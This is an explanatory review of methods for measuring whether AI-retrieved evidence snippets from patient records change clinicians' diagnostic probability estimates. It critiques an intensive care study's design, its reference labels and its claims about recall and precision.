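# Does showing clinicians model-selected evidence change their diagnostic judgements, and how can the change be measured?

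## What is being measured: relevance, change and accuracy

An electronic health record holds the notes that physicians, nurses and other staff have written about a patient, often over many years and about many unrelated complaints. Some AI systems search those notes for clinicians. Given a possible diagnosis, such as pneumonia, the system returns a few short, relevant texts called evidence snippets. Developers hope that clinicians who read the snippets will miss fewer diagnoses, which can happen only if the snippets change what clinicians believe about the patient. To test whether the snippets do this, researchers can ask a clinician, called a clinician annotator, to read a record and estimate how likely the diagnosis is, then show the snippets and ask again. The shift is the second estimate minus the first estimate.

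Patient records have become too long to read in the time available. Patterson, Hekman and colleagues (2024), in *Call me Dr Ishmael*, counted the notes available to emergency physicians in one large US health system. In 2006, the year the system introduced its electronic record, the median visit had 5 earlier notes. By 2022 it had 359, or about 58,700 words, and in nearly one visit in five the record was longer than *Moby-Dick*. At 250 words a minute, the median record would take almost four hours to read. Iscoe, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Emergency Physician EHR Time per Encounter*, used computer logs of 35,187 visits in another US system and found that senior emergency physicians spent a median of 1.05 minutes per patient reviewing records. Residents and other staff may have read more. Much of the text is also repeated. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress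 Notes Across a Decade* calls this problem note bloat, and defines it as the lengthening of notes with repetitive or clinically unhelpful text.

### Copied text and generated text

Some systems show a sentence verbatim from a note. Others use a language model to summarize the note in a new sentence, which can contain claims that are not in the record.

Ahsan, McInerney and colleagues (2023), in *Retrieving Evidence from EHRs with LLMs*, tested both generating evidence and copying it from the notes. Two language models, Flan-T5 and Mistral-Instruct, first answered yes or no to whether a note showed that the patient had, or was at risk of, a given diagnosis. If the answer was yes, the model wrote out the supporting evidence. A third system ranked the sentences in the notes by their similarity to a list of risk factors and copied out the top 20. Three radiologists then compared the snippets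 with the notes. On average, 9.4% of Flan-T5's snippets and 4.9% of Mistral-Instruct's had no support in the notes. The invented evidence was plausible. For a patient with suspected demyelination (loss of the insulating layer around nerve fibres), Flan-T5 produced "numbness and tingling in the arms and legs", a sign of the condition that the notes did not mention.

The radiologists still tended to prefer the generated text because the copied sentences were often mixed with irrelevant material. In the demyelination case, though, one radiologist preferred the copied passages, which came from a pathology report and helped confirm that the patient had a brain tumour instead.

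Rewording a note changes how certain it sounds more often than it invents something outright. In the intensive care study by McInerney, Flynn and colleagues (2024), *Towards Reducing Diagnostic Errors with Interpretable Risk Prediction*, a clinician checked 42 reworded snippets against their source notes and found five wholly or partly unsupported. One described the patient as having "a history of sepsis" where the note had only "R/O", short for "rule out", which marks a condition that staff want to exclude. Annotators had rated three of the five unsupported snippets as useful.

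Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, measured this drift on 1,200 clinical documents. They had three language models from 2025 summarise each document for a colleague and rewrite it for the patient, then checked whether phrases such as "possible pneumonia" had changed. With a plain instruction, the models kept the original degree of certainty in 34% to 46% of the findings they retained, and stated roughly two in five as definite. An explicit instruction to preserve hedges raised the best result to about 63%. These rates are approximate, because software extracted the phrases and reviewers judged 82% of a sample correct. Neither task was snippet retrieval, but a model that condenses a note into one line of evidence could also drop the "possible".

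Copying removes the risk of invention, but a copied sentence may be years out of date, and a set of faithful copies can omit the one note containing evidence against the diagnosis. Omission is common in generated summaries too. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) collected comments from 10 physicians on 147 summaries by an older GPT-4 tool. They counted 46 complaints of missing information and 5 of hallucinated or erroneous information, though one of those 5 concerned the severity of a patient's heart valve disease.

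In a study of changed estimates, someone therefore has to compare every generated snippet with its source note. Otherwise, researchers can't tell from the numbers whether a clinician's estimate changed in response to the patient's history or to something the model made up.

### Relevance, change and accuracy

The easiest approach is to ask clinicians whether a snippet is relevant. Ahsan and colleagues had radiologists rate evidence from "Not Useful" to "Very Useful", with the top grade for evidence that "would likely inform diagnosis". That grade is a prediction about the evidence's effect on judgement, but the radiologists gave no estimate before or after reading, so the prediction could not be checked. Ratings can still help identify poor systems, because a system whose snippets are mostly irrelevant is unlikely to help anyone. However, as McInerney and colleagues put it, rated usefulness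 "does not necessarily matter" if the clinician's decision stays the same.

Researchers need two estimates from the same annotator to tell whether the annotator's judgement changed. To tell whether the change was an improvement, they also need a reference diagnosis, which is the answer they score the estimates against.

Evidence can be rated relevant and change a judgement without making it more accurate, as happened with one patient in the intensive care study. An annotator had read the record and thought cancer unlikely. The system then showed a line copied from the notes: "Basal cell skin ca." The annotator rated it useful for cancer and moved the estimate from "unlikely" to "very likely", the largest move the scale allowed. The reference diagnosis, which a language model had extracted from the patient's later notes, was pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs), with no mention of cancer.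 The estimate had therefore moved away from the reference diagnosis, but a study that collected only usefulness ratings would have counted the snippet as a success.

The annotator's accuracy depends on what "cancer" meant. Basal cell carcinoma is a cancer, so if the question was whether the patient had ever had cancer, the annotator was right and the reference diagnosis was incomplete. If the question was whether cancer would turn out to be a current diagnosis, an old skin lesion is weak evidence. The ratings and the shift are the same either way.

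Research on medical imaging separated accuracy from change in clinicians' thinking decades ago. *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging* (1991) arranges the value of a scan in six levels, from the technical quality of the picture up to costs and benefits for society. Diagnostic accuracy is the second level, and change in the referring physician's thinking is the third. Success at one level is necessary for success at the levels above it but does not guarantee it. *Clinical utility of genomic sequencing*, which applies the scheme to genetic tests, divides the third level into whether the test helps the clinician reach a diagnosis and whether it changes the clinician's earlier estimate. The scheme needs adjusting for evidence snippets because accuracy in it refers to the reading of the scan. A clinician can draw a wrong conclusion from an accurately quoted snippet, so the clinician's estimate after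 seeing it also needs to be checked against the truth.

### How far an estimate ought to move

Judging a shift requires some idea of how large it should have been, and probability theory supplies one. The odds of a diagnosis are the probability that the patient has it divided by the probability that the patient does not. A probability of 20% is therefore odds of 1 to 4. The weight of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio: how often the evidence turns up in patients who have the disease, divided by how often it turns up in patients who do not. Bayes' rule connects the two, as Habibzadeh (2025), in *Diagnostic tests performance indices*, sets out:

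odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose a clinician puts the probability of heart failure at 20%, and a finding appears in the notes of 40% of patients with heart failure and 10% of patients without it. The likelihood ratio is 40% divided by 10%, or 4. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 4 by 4 gives odds of 1 to 1, which is a probability of 50%. Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 100 such patients, 20 have heart failure, and 8 of them have the finding. Of the 80 without heart failure, 8 also have the finding. Half of the 16 patients with the finding therefore have heart failure.

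Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log odds of a 20% probability are ln(0.25), or −1.39. The evidence adds ln(4), or 1.39, and the sum is 0, which corresponds to 50%.

The log-odds scale is useful because the same evidence changes the percentage by different amounts, depending on the patient's starting probability. Habibzadeh gives the example of a positive blood test for prostate cancer with a likelihood ratio of 10.3. The result raises an old man's probability from 80% to 98%, and a young man's from an assumed 5% to about a third. The percentages rise by 18 and about 30 points, but the log odds rise by 2.33 for both men.

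For the clinician who starts at 20% and meets new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, possible responses compare as follows.

| Second estimate | Odds | Likelihood ratio the clinician in effect applied | Shift in log odds | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 0.44 | −0.81 | Wrong direction |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | 1 | 0 | Evidence ignored |
| 30% | 3 to 7 | 1.7 | +0.54 | Too small |
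| 50% | 1 to 1 | 4 | +1.39 | Justified |
| 75% | 3 to 1 | 12 | +2.48 | Too large |

By the same arithmetic, if "unlikely" meant 10% and "very likely" meant 80% in the skin cancer case, the annotator treated four words as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 36.

Brush, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Teaching Bayesian Methods*, used this kind of benchmark with 61 medical students. Each student read a case, estimated the probability of a diagnosis, saw a test result and estimated again. The researchers then used Bayes' rule to calculate what the second estimate would have been, given the student's first estimate and the published accuracy of the test. Using the student's own first estimate matters because two people who disagree at the outset can both respond correctly to the result and still disagree afterwards. Changes smaller than the calculated one are called "conservative" and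 larger ones "liberal". Earlier research had mostly found physicians too conservative or erratic. These students came close to the calculated estimates, with average gaps of 0.4 to 4.3 percentage points depending on how they had been taught, although the design of the exercise may have alerted them to its purpose.

They were also judging tests that had been measured, whereas no table gives readers of snippets the likelihood ratio of a sentence in a nursing note. *Use of Probability Estimates in Medical Communications and Decisions* (1986) comes closer to this problem. Physicians read a case and a written radiology report and estimated the report's likelihood ratio themselves, along with the probabilities before and after it. On average, their estimates agreed quite well with Bayes' formula and with expert radiologists, but individual physicians varied a great deal, as did the experts.

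Even for a well-studied finding, a wide range of second estimates is reasonable. Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, has an estimated likelihood ratio of 3.8 for heart failure in breathless emergency patients, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 to 8.8. For a clinician whose first estimate was 20%, any second estimate from 30% to 69% is consistent with that interval. A researcher could fairly call a second estimate of 10% a mistake and one of 95% an overreaction, but would have no grounds for preferring 45% to 55%.

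A justified change can also look wrong in a single patient. In the example above, 8 of the 16 patients with the finding do not have heart failure. Raising the estimate from 20% to 50% makes it less accurate for those 8, even though the clinician was right to raise it. A large, unjustified change will also sometimes reach the correct diagnosis by chance. Researchers therefore need to measure accuracy across many patients, with a formula that scores each estimate against the reference diagnosis.

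### When the estimate should stay where it is

The table's label for an unchanged estimate, "evidence ignored", is correct only if the evidence is new to the clinician. Suppose the clinician had already found the passage while reading the record and had gone from 20% to 50% because of it. The first estimate is then 50% and already accounts for the passage. If the system shows the same passage, the estimate should stay at 50%, however relevant the passage is. Applying the likelihood ratio of 4 again would count the finding twice and raise the estimate to 80%.

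Log odds can be added across pieces of evidence only when each piece provides information that the others do not. Note bloat can break this condition in practice, since staff may copy one chest X-ray result into a week of daily notes, and the seven copies together provide no more evidence than the original.

Other snippets should not change a clinician's judgement because their likelihood ratio is close to 1. Ahsan and colleagues graded such evidence as "Weak Correlation". Their example is a motorcycle accident offered as evidence of air inside the skull. An accident can cause a head injury that lets air in, but the accident alone is little evidence that a particular patient has this condition. A clinician may also keep the same judgement because a generated snippet contradicts the note it came from.

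A passage the clinician has already read can still justify a change in judgement if the clinician had skimmed it or missed its importance. Researchers therefore need to know what each annotator had read and understood before the snippets appeared, which annotators may not remember reliably. Some annotators in the intensive care study reported having already seen snippets that the source note did not support. McInerney and colleagues think these statements had probably been true of the patients at some other time. A log of the notes each annotator opened would be more reliable evidence, although annotators may open a note without reading it.

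## An intensive care study that recorded changed estimates

In an intensive care study, McInerney and colleagues asked clinician annotators how likely three diagnoses were, showed them snippets from the patient's notes, and then asked whether the snippets had changed their estimates. Annotators changed at least one estimate in 7 of 58 sessions. Seven sessions are too few to tell whether the snippets help, and the language model that generated most of them dates from 2022. The study matters because it lists every changed estimate next to the snippet the annotator found most useful, so readers can check the count themselves.

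### The radiology study that came before it

Several of the same researchers had worked on the radiology study by Ahsan and colleagues, which collected ratings but no estimates. That study used the records of patients at two Boston hospitals who had a brain scan within 48 hours of an emergency or urgent care visit. It covered 16 pairs, each matching a patient with a possible diagnosis. For each pair, the radiologist imagined reviewing the patient's scan and being concerned about that diagnosis, then checked each snippet against its source note and graded its relevance.

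Radiologists found 48% of Mistral-Instruct's snippets useful at one hospital and 59% at the other. The rates were 42% and 48% for Flan-T5, and 34% and 40% for the system that copied sentences. To check how consistently they graded, all three radiologists graded the same ten snippets about one patient. Their average agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That is fairly good, but ten snippets about one patient are weak evidence that the several hundred other grades are reliable.

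The result with the most practical value was that the model's confidence helps distinguish real snippets from invented ones. A language model assigns a probability to each word it writes, and the average log probability over a snippet serves as a measure of its confidence. When a real snippet and an invented one are picked at random, the real one has the higher confidence more than 90% of the time, so a developer could withhold snippets that fall below some threshold. Researchers are still working on filters for invented text. *CARE* (2026) describes one for medical summaries that flagged 73 of the 83 sentences clinicians had identified as hallucinated.

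A filter cannot recover evidence that the model missed. Ahsan and colleagues had radiologists look up which diagnoses 20 patients received over the following year and then mark 200 earlier notes that contained evidence for those diagnoses. Flan-T5 found 70% of those notes and Mistral-Instruct found 58%. The copying system found 80% but returned more irrelevant text.

McInerney and colleagues kept the method for retrieving evidence and added the estimates that the radiology study lacked.

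### How the system turned notes into a risk

The intensive care system covered cancer, pneumonia and pulmonary oedema. The researchers treated pulmonary oedema as interchangeable with heart failure. They chose these conditions because cancers, infections and vascular disorders account for about three quarters of the serious harm from misdiagnosis. In intensive care, infections mostly appear as pneumonia, and vascular disorders as pulmonary oedema. The records came from MIMIC-III, a public database of patients treated at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012.

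As in the radiology study, a second prompt asked Flan-T5 for evidence only if it had answered yes about a note. Ahsan and colleagues had earlier tried asking for the answer and the reasons in one prompt, using 40 notes from patients without the diagnosis in question. Flan-T5 answered no for only 3 of them, and in one case Mistral-Instruct listed a cool bath, ice packs and a fan as things that might put a patient at risk of air inside the skull. With two prompts, both models answered no for all 40.

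McInerney and colleagues also had the model search for more than 20 risk factors that a clinician on the team had listed, such as trouble swallowing for pneumonia and night sweats for cancer. Each search returned at most one snippet per note.

A smaller language model, ClinicalBERT, then converted each snippet into a list of numbers. The system combined these numbers with weights it had learned for each diagnosis, which gave the snippet one score for pneumonia, one for pulmonary oedema and one for cancer. A positive score raises the predicted risk and a negative score lowers it. To get the risk for the patient, the system averaged the scores and added a baseline:

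log odds of the diagnosis = b + (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_E) / E

Here b is the log odds of the diagnosis among the training patients, s₁ is the score of the first snippet, and E is the number of snippets. The researchers trained the weights to predict diagnoses that a language model had extracted from the patients' later notes.

Because each snippet contributes separately, the system can also calculate the risk as if that snippet were the only one, by adding its score to b. The researchers call this the snippet's "vote". Suppose that 20% of patients have pneumonia, so that b is −1.39, and that a snippet scores +1.39. Its vote is 50%. If the system also finds three snippets that score 0, the average score falls to 0.35 and the patient's overall risk is 26%. An annotator would see 26% for the patient and 50% beside the snippet.

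Bayes' rule would add the scores of independent findings instead of averaging them, and three uninformative snippets would then leave the risk at 50%. McInerney and colleagues averaged because the number of snippets varied from patient to patient and averaging worked better in practice. Averaging also limits the effect of copied notes, since seven identical snippets on their own produce the same average as one. But when most snippets are uninformative, the few informative ones need very large scores to change the result. The researchers suspected that this was one reason the votes looked inflated. Their plot of scores for generated snippets runs to about 125, and a score of 10 already multiplies the odds by 22,000. They told annotators to judge a vote mostly by its direction.

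The system predicted diagnoses moderately well. Given one patient with a diagnosis and one without it, the system assigned the higher risk to the patient with the diagnosis about 73% of the time. A version that scored sentences copied from the notes did so about 80% of the time, so the generated snippets had lost some information useful for prediction. The team accepted the loss because their aim was to inform clinicians. McInerney reports in *Research Statement* that clinicians the team worked with cared more about a summary of the relevant information than about an accurate prediction.

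### The annotator's screen, step by step

Each session simulated a clinician who has little time and is meeting an intensive care patient for the first time. The annotator began by reading the patient's record, which held about 26 reports. McInerney and colleagues asked annotators to spend a few minutes at most on this, and they took almost 3 on average. That is a lot to read in 3 minutes, but far less than the hundreds of notes that emergency physicians now face, so annotators had a better chance than most clinicians of finding the important passages themselves.

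The annotator then said whether the record already stated a diagnosis explicitly. If it did, the researchers skipped the remaining questions, because the system is meant for patients whose diagnosis is still uncertain. Otherwise the annotator rated each of the three diagnoses as "unlikely", "somewhat likely" or "very likely". The annotator gave these first estimates before seeing any model output.

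The annotator then saw the model's overall risk for each diagnosis and said whether the figures matched their intuition. Next, they read the snippets one at a time, each shown with its vote. They graded how useful each snippet was for each diagnosis and, if it was useful, said whether the vote made sense and whether they recognised the passage from their earlier reading. After two snippets, they could stop or ask for more, up to ten. Finally, they said whether any of the evidence had affected their first estimates.

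Annotators gave their first estimate before seeing the model's output, so that estimate cannot reflect it. By the time they gave their final answer, they had seen both the text and the model's risks, so either could have influenced them. Annotators also decided how much evidence to read. Those who were still unsure after two snippets could ask for a third, so comparing people who read two snippets with people who read six would partly compare easy cases with hard ones.

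### Usefulness ratings in the three arms

Four clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, completed the 58 sessions on 24 cases. Up to three of them worked on the same case, each with a different, randomly assigned version of the system. One version showed generated snippets ranked by the language model's confidence. Another showed sentences copied from the notes, with the largest scores first. The full system showed generated snippets with the largest scores first.

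| Arm | Sessions | Snippets graded | Useful or very useful | Sessions with a changed estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generated text, by confidence | 19 | 55 | 10 (18%) | 2 |
| Copied sentences, by score | 19 | 56 | 13 (23%) | 3 |
| Generated text, by score (full system) | 20 | 53 | 20 (38%) | 2 |
| All | 58 | 164 | 43 (26%) | 7 |

The counts of useful snippets are calculated from the percentages that McInerney and colleagues give for each annotator. For their own summary, they average those percentages, weighting each annotator equally, and get 24%, 26% and 38%.

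The paper describes the full system's lead over both other arms as significant but reports no test. A simple comparison of proportions suggests that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 2% of the time against the confidence-ordered snippets and 10% of the time against the copied sentences. These figures are too favourable because they treat every snippet as independent, when only four people graded them and their standards differed. One annotator found 1 of 20 confidence-ordered snippets useful, and another found 3 of 6.

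In every arm, the snippets that annotators graded as useful included many they did not remember from their own reading. The list of changed estimates does not show whether the annotator had already seen the snippet.

A clinician later judged five snippets wholly or partly unsupported, four from the full system and one from the confidence-ordered arm. This is the pattern we would expect from Ahsan and colleagues' finding about confidence, but five cases are too few to confirm it. Most of the errors distorted something real. Flan-T5 wrote that a patient had a bleeding colon lesion when the note said the lesion was gone, and it described a pituitary adenoma as a brain tumour, a term clinicians do not usually use for that growth. It also gave a patient a history of heart failure based on a truncated note that mentioned only bypass surgery. Annotators had graded these three snippets as useful.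 If they are among the full system's 20 useful snippets, 17 of its 53 snippets (32%) were both useful and supported. None of the five unsupported snippets appears beside a changed estimate.

These error rates are weak evidence about current systems. Flan-T5 XXL has 11 billion parameters, and in the radiology study it read notes in pieces of at most 750 tokens, or several hundred words. Hospitals now use models that can read years of notes at once, but unsupported statements persist. Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, describe ChatEHR, a Stanford system that lets clinicians question a patient's whole record. An automated check of 719 summaries from late 2025 found an average of 0.73 statements per summary with no source in the record and 1.60 that contradicted it. Half of the summaries had at most one such statement. Stanford University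 (2026) reports feedback on 100 AI-written discharge summaries, in which hallucinations were rare (2%) but inaccuracies (20%) and omissions (25%) were more common. Neither set of figures can be compared directly with Flan-T5's 5 in 42, because a summary contains many more statements than a snippet does.

The intensive care system's task was closer to retrieving a specific fact. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports that several open models, run without sending data outside, accurately found patient-specific information in long records, although some of their errors were clinically significant. Repeating the intensive care study with a 2026 model would probably give annotators better snippets, but would not by itself give better evidence about how the snippets affect their judgement.

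### Seven sessions, eight changed estimates

In an appendix, McInerney and colleagues list the sessions in which estimates changed. The caption gives the number as five, but the list has seven rows and the main text also gives seven. The last column of the table below shows which of the three diagnoses, if any, the language model extracted from the patient's later notes.

| Annotator | Arm | Change | Most useful snippet | Later diagnosis |
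| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Generated, by confidence | Pneumonia: unlikely to somewhat likely | Extensive consolidation (airless, filled lung tissue) in the right lung | Pneumonia |
| 4 | Generated, by confidence | Pulmonary oedema: unlikely to somewhat likely | Atrial fibrillation on a heart tracing | Pulmonary oedema |
| 3 | Copied, by score | Cancer: unlikely to very likely | "Basal cell skin ca." | Pulmonary oedema |
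| 4 | Copied, by score | Cancer: unlikely to somewhat likely | Patient waiting for a "biopsy" | Pulmonary oedema |
| 4 | Copied, by score | Pneumonia: somewhat likely to very likely; pulmonary oedema: somewhat likely to unlikely | Lung opacity that could be collapse, aspiration or pneumonia | None |
| 1 | Full system | Pneumonia: somewhat likely to very likely | Chest X-ray showed pneumonia, probably from aspiration | None |
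| 4 | Full system | Cancer: unlikely to very likely | History of CLL (chronic lymphocytic leukaemia) | None |

Annotators changed eight estimates, two of them in the same session. They raised seven and lowered one. Two of the increases, both for cancer, crossed the whole scale from "unlikely" to "very likely". With three diagnoses per session, annotators gave 174 first estimates, of which they changed about 5%.

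The annotators changed an estimate in 7 of 58 sessions, or 12%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 23%. That interval assumes the sessions were independent, but the same four annotators did all of them, and some sessions concerned the same patient. Annotator 4 changed an estimate in 4 of 15 sessions, while the other three together did so in 3 of 43, or 7%. The rate among a new group of clinicians could easily fall outside the interval.

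The arms differed far more in their usefulness ratings than in the number of sessions with a changed estimate. Annotators found twice as many useful snippets in the full system as in the confidence-ordered arm, yet estimates changed in two sessions in each. Estimates changed in three sessions with the copied sentences, which received middling ratings. This is a reason not to use ratings as a substitute for measured shifts, but it does not show that the arms had equal effects. For the full system, 2 sessions in 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 3% to 30%, so one version could change estimates three times as often as another and still yield the same counts.

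The seven upward changes also do not show that clinicians are easily persuaded of a diagnosis, because the prompts and the rating scale both made upward changes more likely. Flan-T5 was prompted for reasons why a patient might have a disease but not for reasons against it, so the generated snippets mostly supported a diagnosis. The only downward change occurred with copied sentences, when an X-ray report that fitted pneumonia led the annotator to lower the estimate for pulmonary oedema. Five of the eight changes started from "unlikely", the lowest point on the scale, so they could only be upward.

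The atrial fibrillation snippet has a different problem. Its description of the heart tracing is followed by the sentence "The patient is at risk of pulmonary edema." That reads like Flan-T5's answer to the question in the prompt, why the patient was at risk, and not like part of a report on a heart tracing. The annotator therefore saw both a finding and a conclusion, and may have responded to either. The finding alone could have justified a higher estimate, since atrial fibrillation is evidence of heart failure.

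### The claim about recall and precision

McInerney and colleagues conclude that the evidence increased clinicians' recall and decreased their precision. Recall is the share of patients with a diagnosis whom the clinician identifies. Precision is the share of identified patients who have the diagnosis. Calculating either requires a rule for converting a three-level estimate into a yes or a no. The paper does not state one, nor does it report the annotators' recall or precision before or after they saw the snippets. The conclusion is based on the seven sessions in the table.

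If "somewhat likely" counts as a yes, the changes add two correct diagnoses and three incorrect ones, and remove one incorrect one. Recall rises, as the researchers say. The net addition of two correct and two incorrect diagnoses lowers precision only if it was above 50% to begin with, and the starting precision is unknown.

If only "very likely" counts as a yes, the changes add four incorrect diagnoses and no correct ones, so recall is unchanged and precision falls. The data therefore support the researchers' interpretation under a lenient rule, given an assumption about the starting point, but contradict half of it under this strict rule.

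Only two of the seven upward changes match a later diagnosis, and both came from the confidence-ordered arm. The full system, which the paper proposes, changed two estimates. By this scoring both got worse, so the full system contributed nothing to the gain in recall.

That verdict is probably too harsh on the annotators who used it. One of them had read that a chest X-ray showed pneumonia, and the other that the patient had a history of leukaemia, a cancer. It would have been strange to ignore either. The language model extracted neither diagnosis from the later notes, so both changes count as errors. Clinicians checked the diagnoses that the model did extract and found about 80% or more correct for each condition, but this check could not reveal the diagnoses it missed. If those two patients did have the diagnoses, four of the seven upward changes were right instead of two, and recall rises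 under the strict rule as well.

### Changes that might have happened anyway

Every annotator in every arm saw the model's risk estimates and text that the system had selected. The researchers did not ask anyone for a second estimate without showing snippets, or show anyone sham evidence, such as randomly chosen sentences presented in the same way. Comparing the arms can therefore show whether one version of the system changed more estimates than another, but not how many of the seven sessions would have ended with a changed estimate if the snippets had been worthless.

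Some estimates would probably have changed without the snippets. A clinician who has skimmed 26 reports in 3 minutes has good reason to reconsider when asked about the same patient again. The annotators spent extra time on the case and could reopen the notes, although the researchers discouraged it. They had also seen the model's risk for each diagnosis, which might have changed an estimate before they read any evidence. The published data don't show how many of the seven changes came from the snippets. It would be roughly four if annotators with no snippets had changed an estimate in 3 of 58 sessions, and none if they had done so in 7.

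The problem is worse because the annotators were also co-authors. They knew what the system was for, and the final question was whether the evidence had affected their estimates. People who hope that a tool works may be more likely to answer yes.

The count could also be too low. An annotator whose private estimate went from 10% to 25% might have called both "unlikely", and the study would have recorded no change. The final question also relied on annotators to notice that they had changed their minds and to attribute the change to the evidence. Someone whose estimate rose gradually over several snippets, none of which seemed decisive, might have answered no.

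A sham arm, in which annotators saw randomly selected snippets, would have separated the effect of the snippets' content from the effect of the rest of the procedure. Annotators in this arm would have read the same records, seen the same overall risks and answered the same questions, without knowing whether their snippets were random or the system's best evidence. If annotators with real snippets changed their estimates more often than those in the sham arm, by more than chance would explain, the difference would be due to what the snippets said.

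## Choosing cases and deciding what the right diagnosis was

A sham arm can show that the content of the snippets changed clinicians' estimates. To find out whether the new estimates were better, researchers need patients whose diagnosis was still uncertain when the annotator read the record, and a trustworthy later diagnosis to compare the estimates with. In the intensive care study, a language model supplied the diagnoses used for comparison.

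### Where to cut the record

Researchers can simulate a decision by splitting a patient's record at a cut-off time. They show the annotator the earlier part and take the correct diagnosis from the later part. McInerney and colleagues picked each cut-off at random and used the same one for every annotator who worked on the case. A random cut-off stops researchers from choosing moments that make the system look good, but it may fall on a day when no one is making a decision, or after a doctor has already recorded the diagnosis.

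A cut-off tied to a clinical event avoids this. In *Comparing clinical assessments of pneumonia to bronchoalveolar lavage results*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked intensive care doctors how likely pneumonia was on the day they washed fluid through part of the patient's lung to test for infection. The doctors were unsure enough to order the test, and the result came afterwards.

An entry in a patient's record may carry an earlier date than the one on which staff could first read it. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, advise researchers to fix the time of prediction in advance and use only data that the record system had stored by then. Their example is billing codes, which hospitals finalise after discharge. A model given only those codes ranked patients who died in hospital as being at higher risk of death than patients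 who survived about 98% of the time, helped by codes such as "brain death". An annotator who read text written after the outcome was known would seem just as perceptive.

The record also has to be long enough for a clinician to miss something. McInerney and colleagues required more than 10 reports for all but three of their cases. But they excluded records with more than 200 reports to reduce computation, and so left out the patients a search tool should help most. The median emergency patient in Patterson and colleagues' study would have been over that limit.

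The researchers relied on annotators to spot records that already stated a diagnosis, so a case stayed in the study if the annotator overlooked the statement. This probably happened in two of the seven sessions with a changed estimate, where the most useful snippets were a history of chronic lymphocytic leukaemia (CLL) and a chest X-ray that had shown pneumonia. Pointing out an overlooked diagnosis may be the most valuable thing such a system does, but that differs from helping a clinician weigh ambiguous evidence. A second clinician with plenty of time could read each record up to the cut-off and mark which of these two tasks it involves, so that researchers can analyse the groups separately.

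The sample should also include patients who do not have the diagnosis, some of whom have notes containing misleading hints. Without them, a system that raised every estimate would seem to improve every judgement.

### Answers extracted from later notes

McInerney and colleagues used three prompts to have Flan-T5 extract the reference diagnoses from the notes after the cut-off. They first asked the model whether a report contained a confident diagnosis. If the answer was yes, they asked it to work out the correct diagnosis step by step. They then asked it to turn that answer into a list of terms. Software matched each term to cancer, pneumonia or pulmonary oedema, first by wording and then by similarity in meaning, and dropped the terms that matched none of them.

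Small details of the prompts affected the model's answers. At first the third prompt did not allow for an empty list, and the model sometimes listed pneumonia when the text had ruled it out, so the researchers added "or write none". The model also seemed to rely on the admitting diagnosis, an early guess that the rest of the report can contradict, so they deleted it from the text.

Clinicians then checked whether the report behind each label gave the diagnosis with confidence and, if so, whether an earlier report had probably already done so. For each condition, about 80% or more of the labels were correct. All four clinicians also judged the same eight labels so that their agreement could be measured. Fleiss' kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two people, was 0.68 when they sorted the labels into three categories (wrong, correct but late, correct and on time) and 0.86 when they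 sorted them only into right and wrong. They disagreed mostly about timing, though eight labels is a very small sample.

"Correct" in this check means that the report states the diagnosis, which may itself be wrong. McInerney and colleagues assume that a diagnosis doctors eventually recorded with confidence was right, though they acknowledge that doctors are sometimes wrong. This assumption is awkward for a tool meant to prevent missed diagnoses, because if the treating team never found a patient's cancer, no later note mentions it, and the study counts an annotator who spots it as mistaken.

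The history of CLL caused a related problem. The annotator who raised the estimate for cancer after reading it was scored wrong because the later notes yielded no cancer label. Those notes may have omitted the leukaemia or mentioned it only as history, or the software may not have recognised "CLL" as a cancer. In any of these cases, the annotator's inference was reasonable. The annotator was judging how likely cancer was, while the label recorded whether a later report contained a confident diagnosis of it. A more precise question, such as "Does this patient have active cancer today?", would remove most of the ambiguity, provided that whoever sets the reference diagnosis answers the same question. For an acute illness, the question also needs a time limit. Otherwise, pneumonia that begins two weeks after the cut-off counts as the right answer for a patient whose lungs were clear at the cut-off.

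Nobody measured how many diagnoses Flan-T5 missed. *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what to expect from later models. It compared 46 models with human readers at deciding which of 29 conditions each of 380 notes documented. GPT-4 found 61% of the conditions that the readers had marked (its recall), and 83% of its positive answers were correct (its precision). For Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, recall was 76% and precision 70%. Some of the apparent misses may be the readers' mistakes, since a medical student labelled one hospital's notes and a junior radiologist the other's, both under supervision. The newest models tested date from early 2025, and current ones may do better, but the newer and larger models in the test had improved mainly in precision rather than recall. If annotators correctly raised their estimates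 for 20 patients, labels with GPT-4's recall would miss the diagnosis in about 8 of them, and those correct changes would be counted as errors.

### Billing codes, later tests and panels

Billing codes are already in the database, but hospitals assign them to get paid. In *Validating ICD code case definitions for condition case ascertainment in multimorbidity measurement*, Kang, Tseng and Wei (2026) checked the codes for 23 chronic conditions against patients' charts at a Los Angeles health system. On average, 90% of patients with a code had the condition, but only 63% of those coded with an overactive thyroid did. Staff had often entered the osteoporosis code when ordering the test, before anyone had confirmed the disease. A code can also stand for a diagnosis that doctors considered and rejected, according to *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction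 and Preparation*. A study that used such codes as the right diagnoses would count annotators as correct when they shared a suspicion that proved false.

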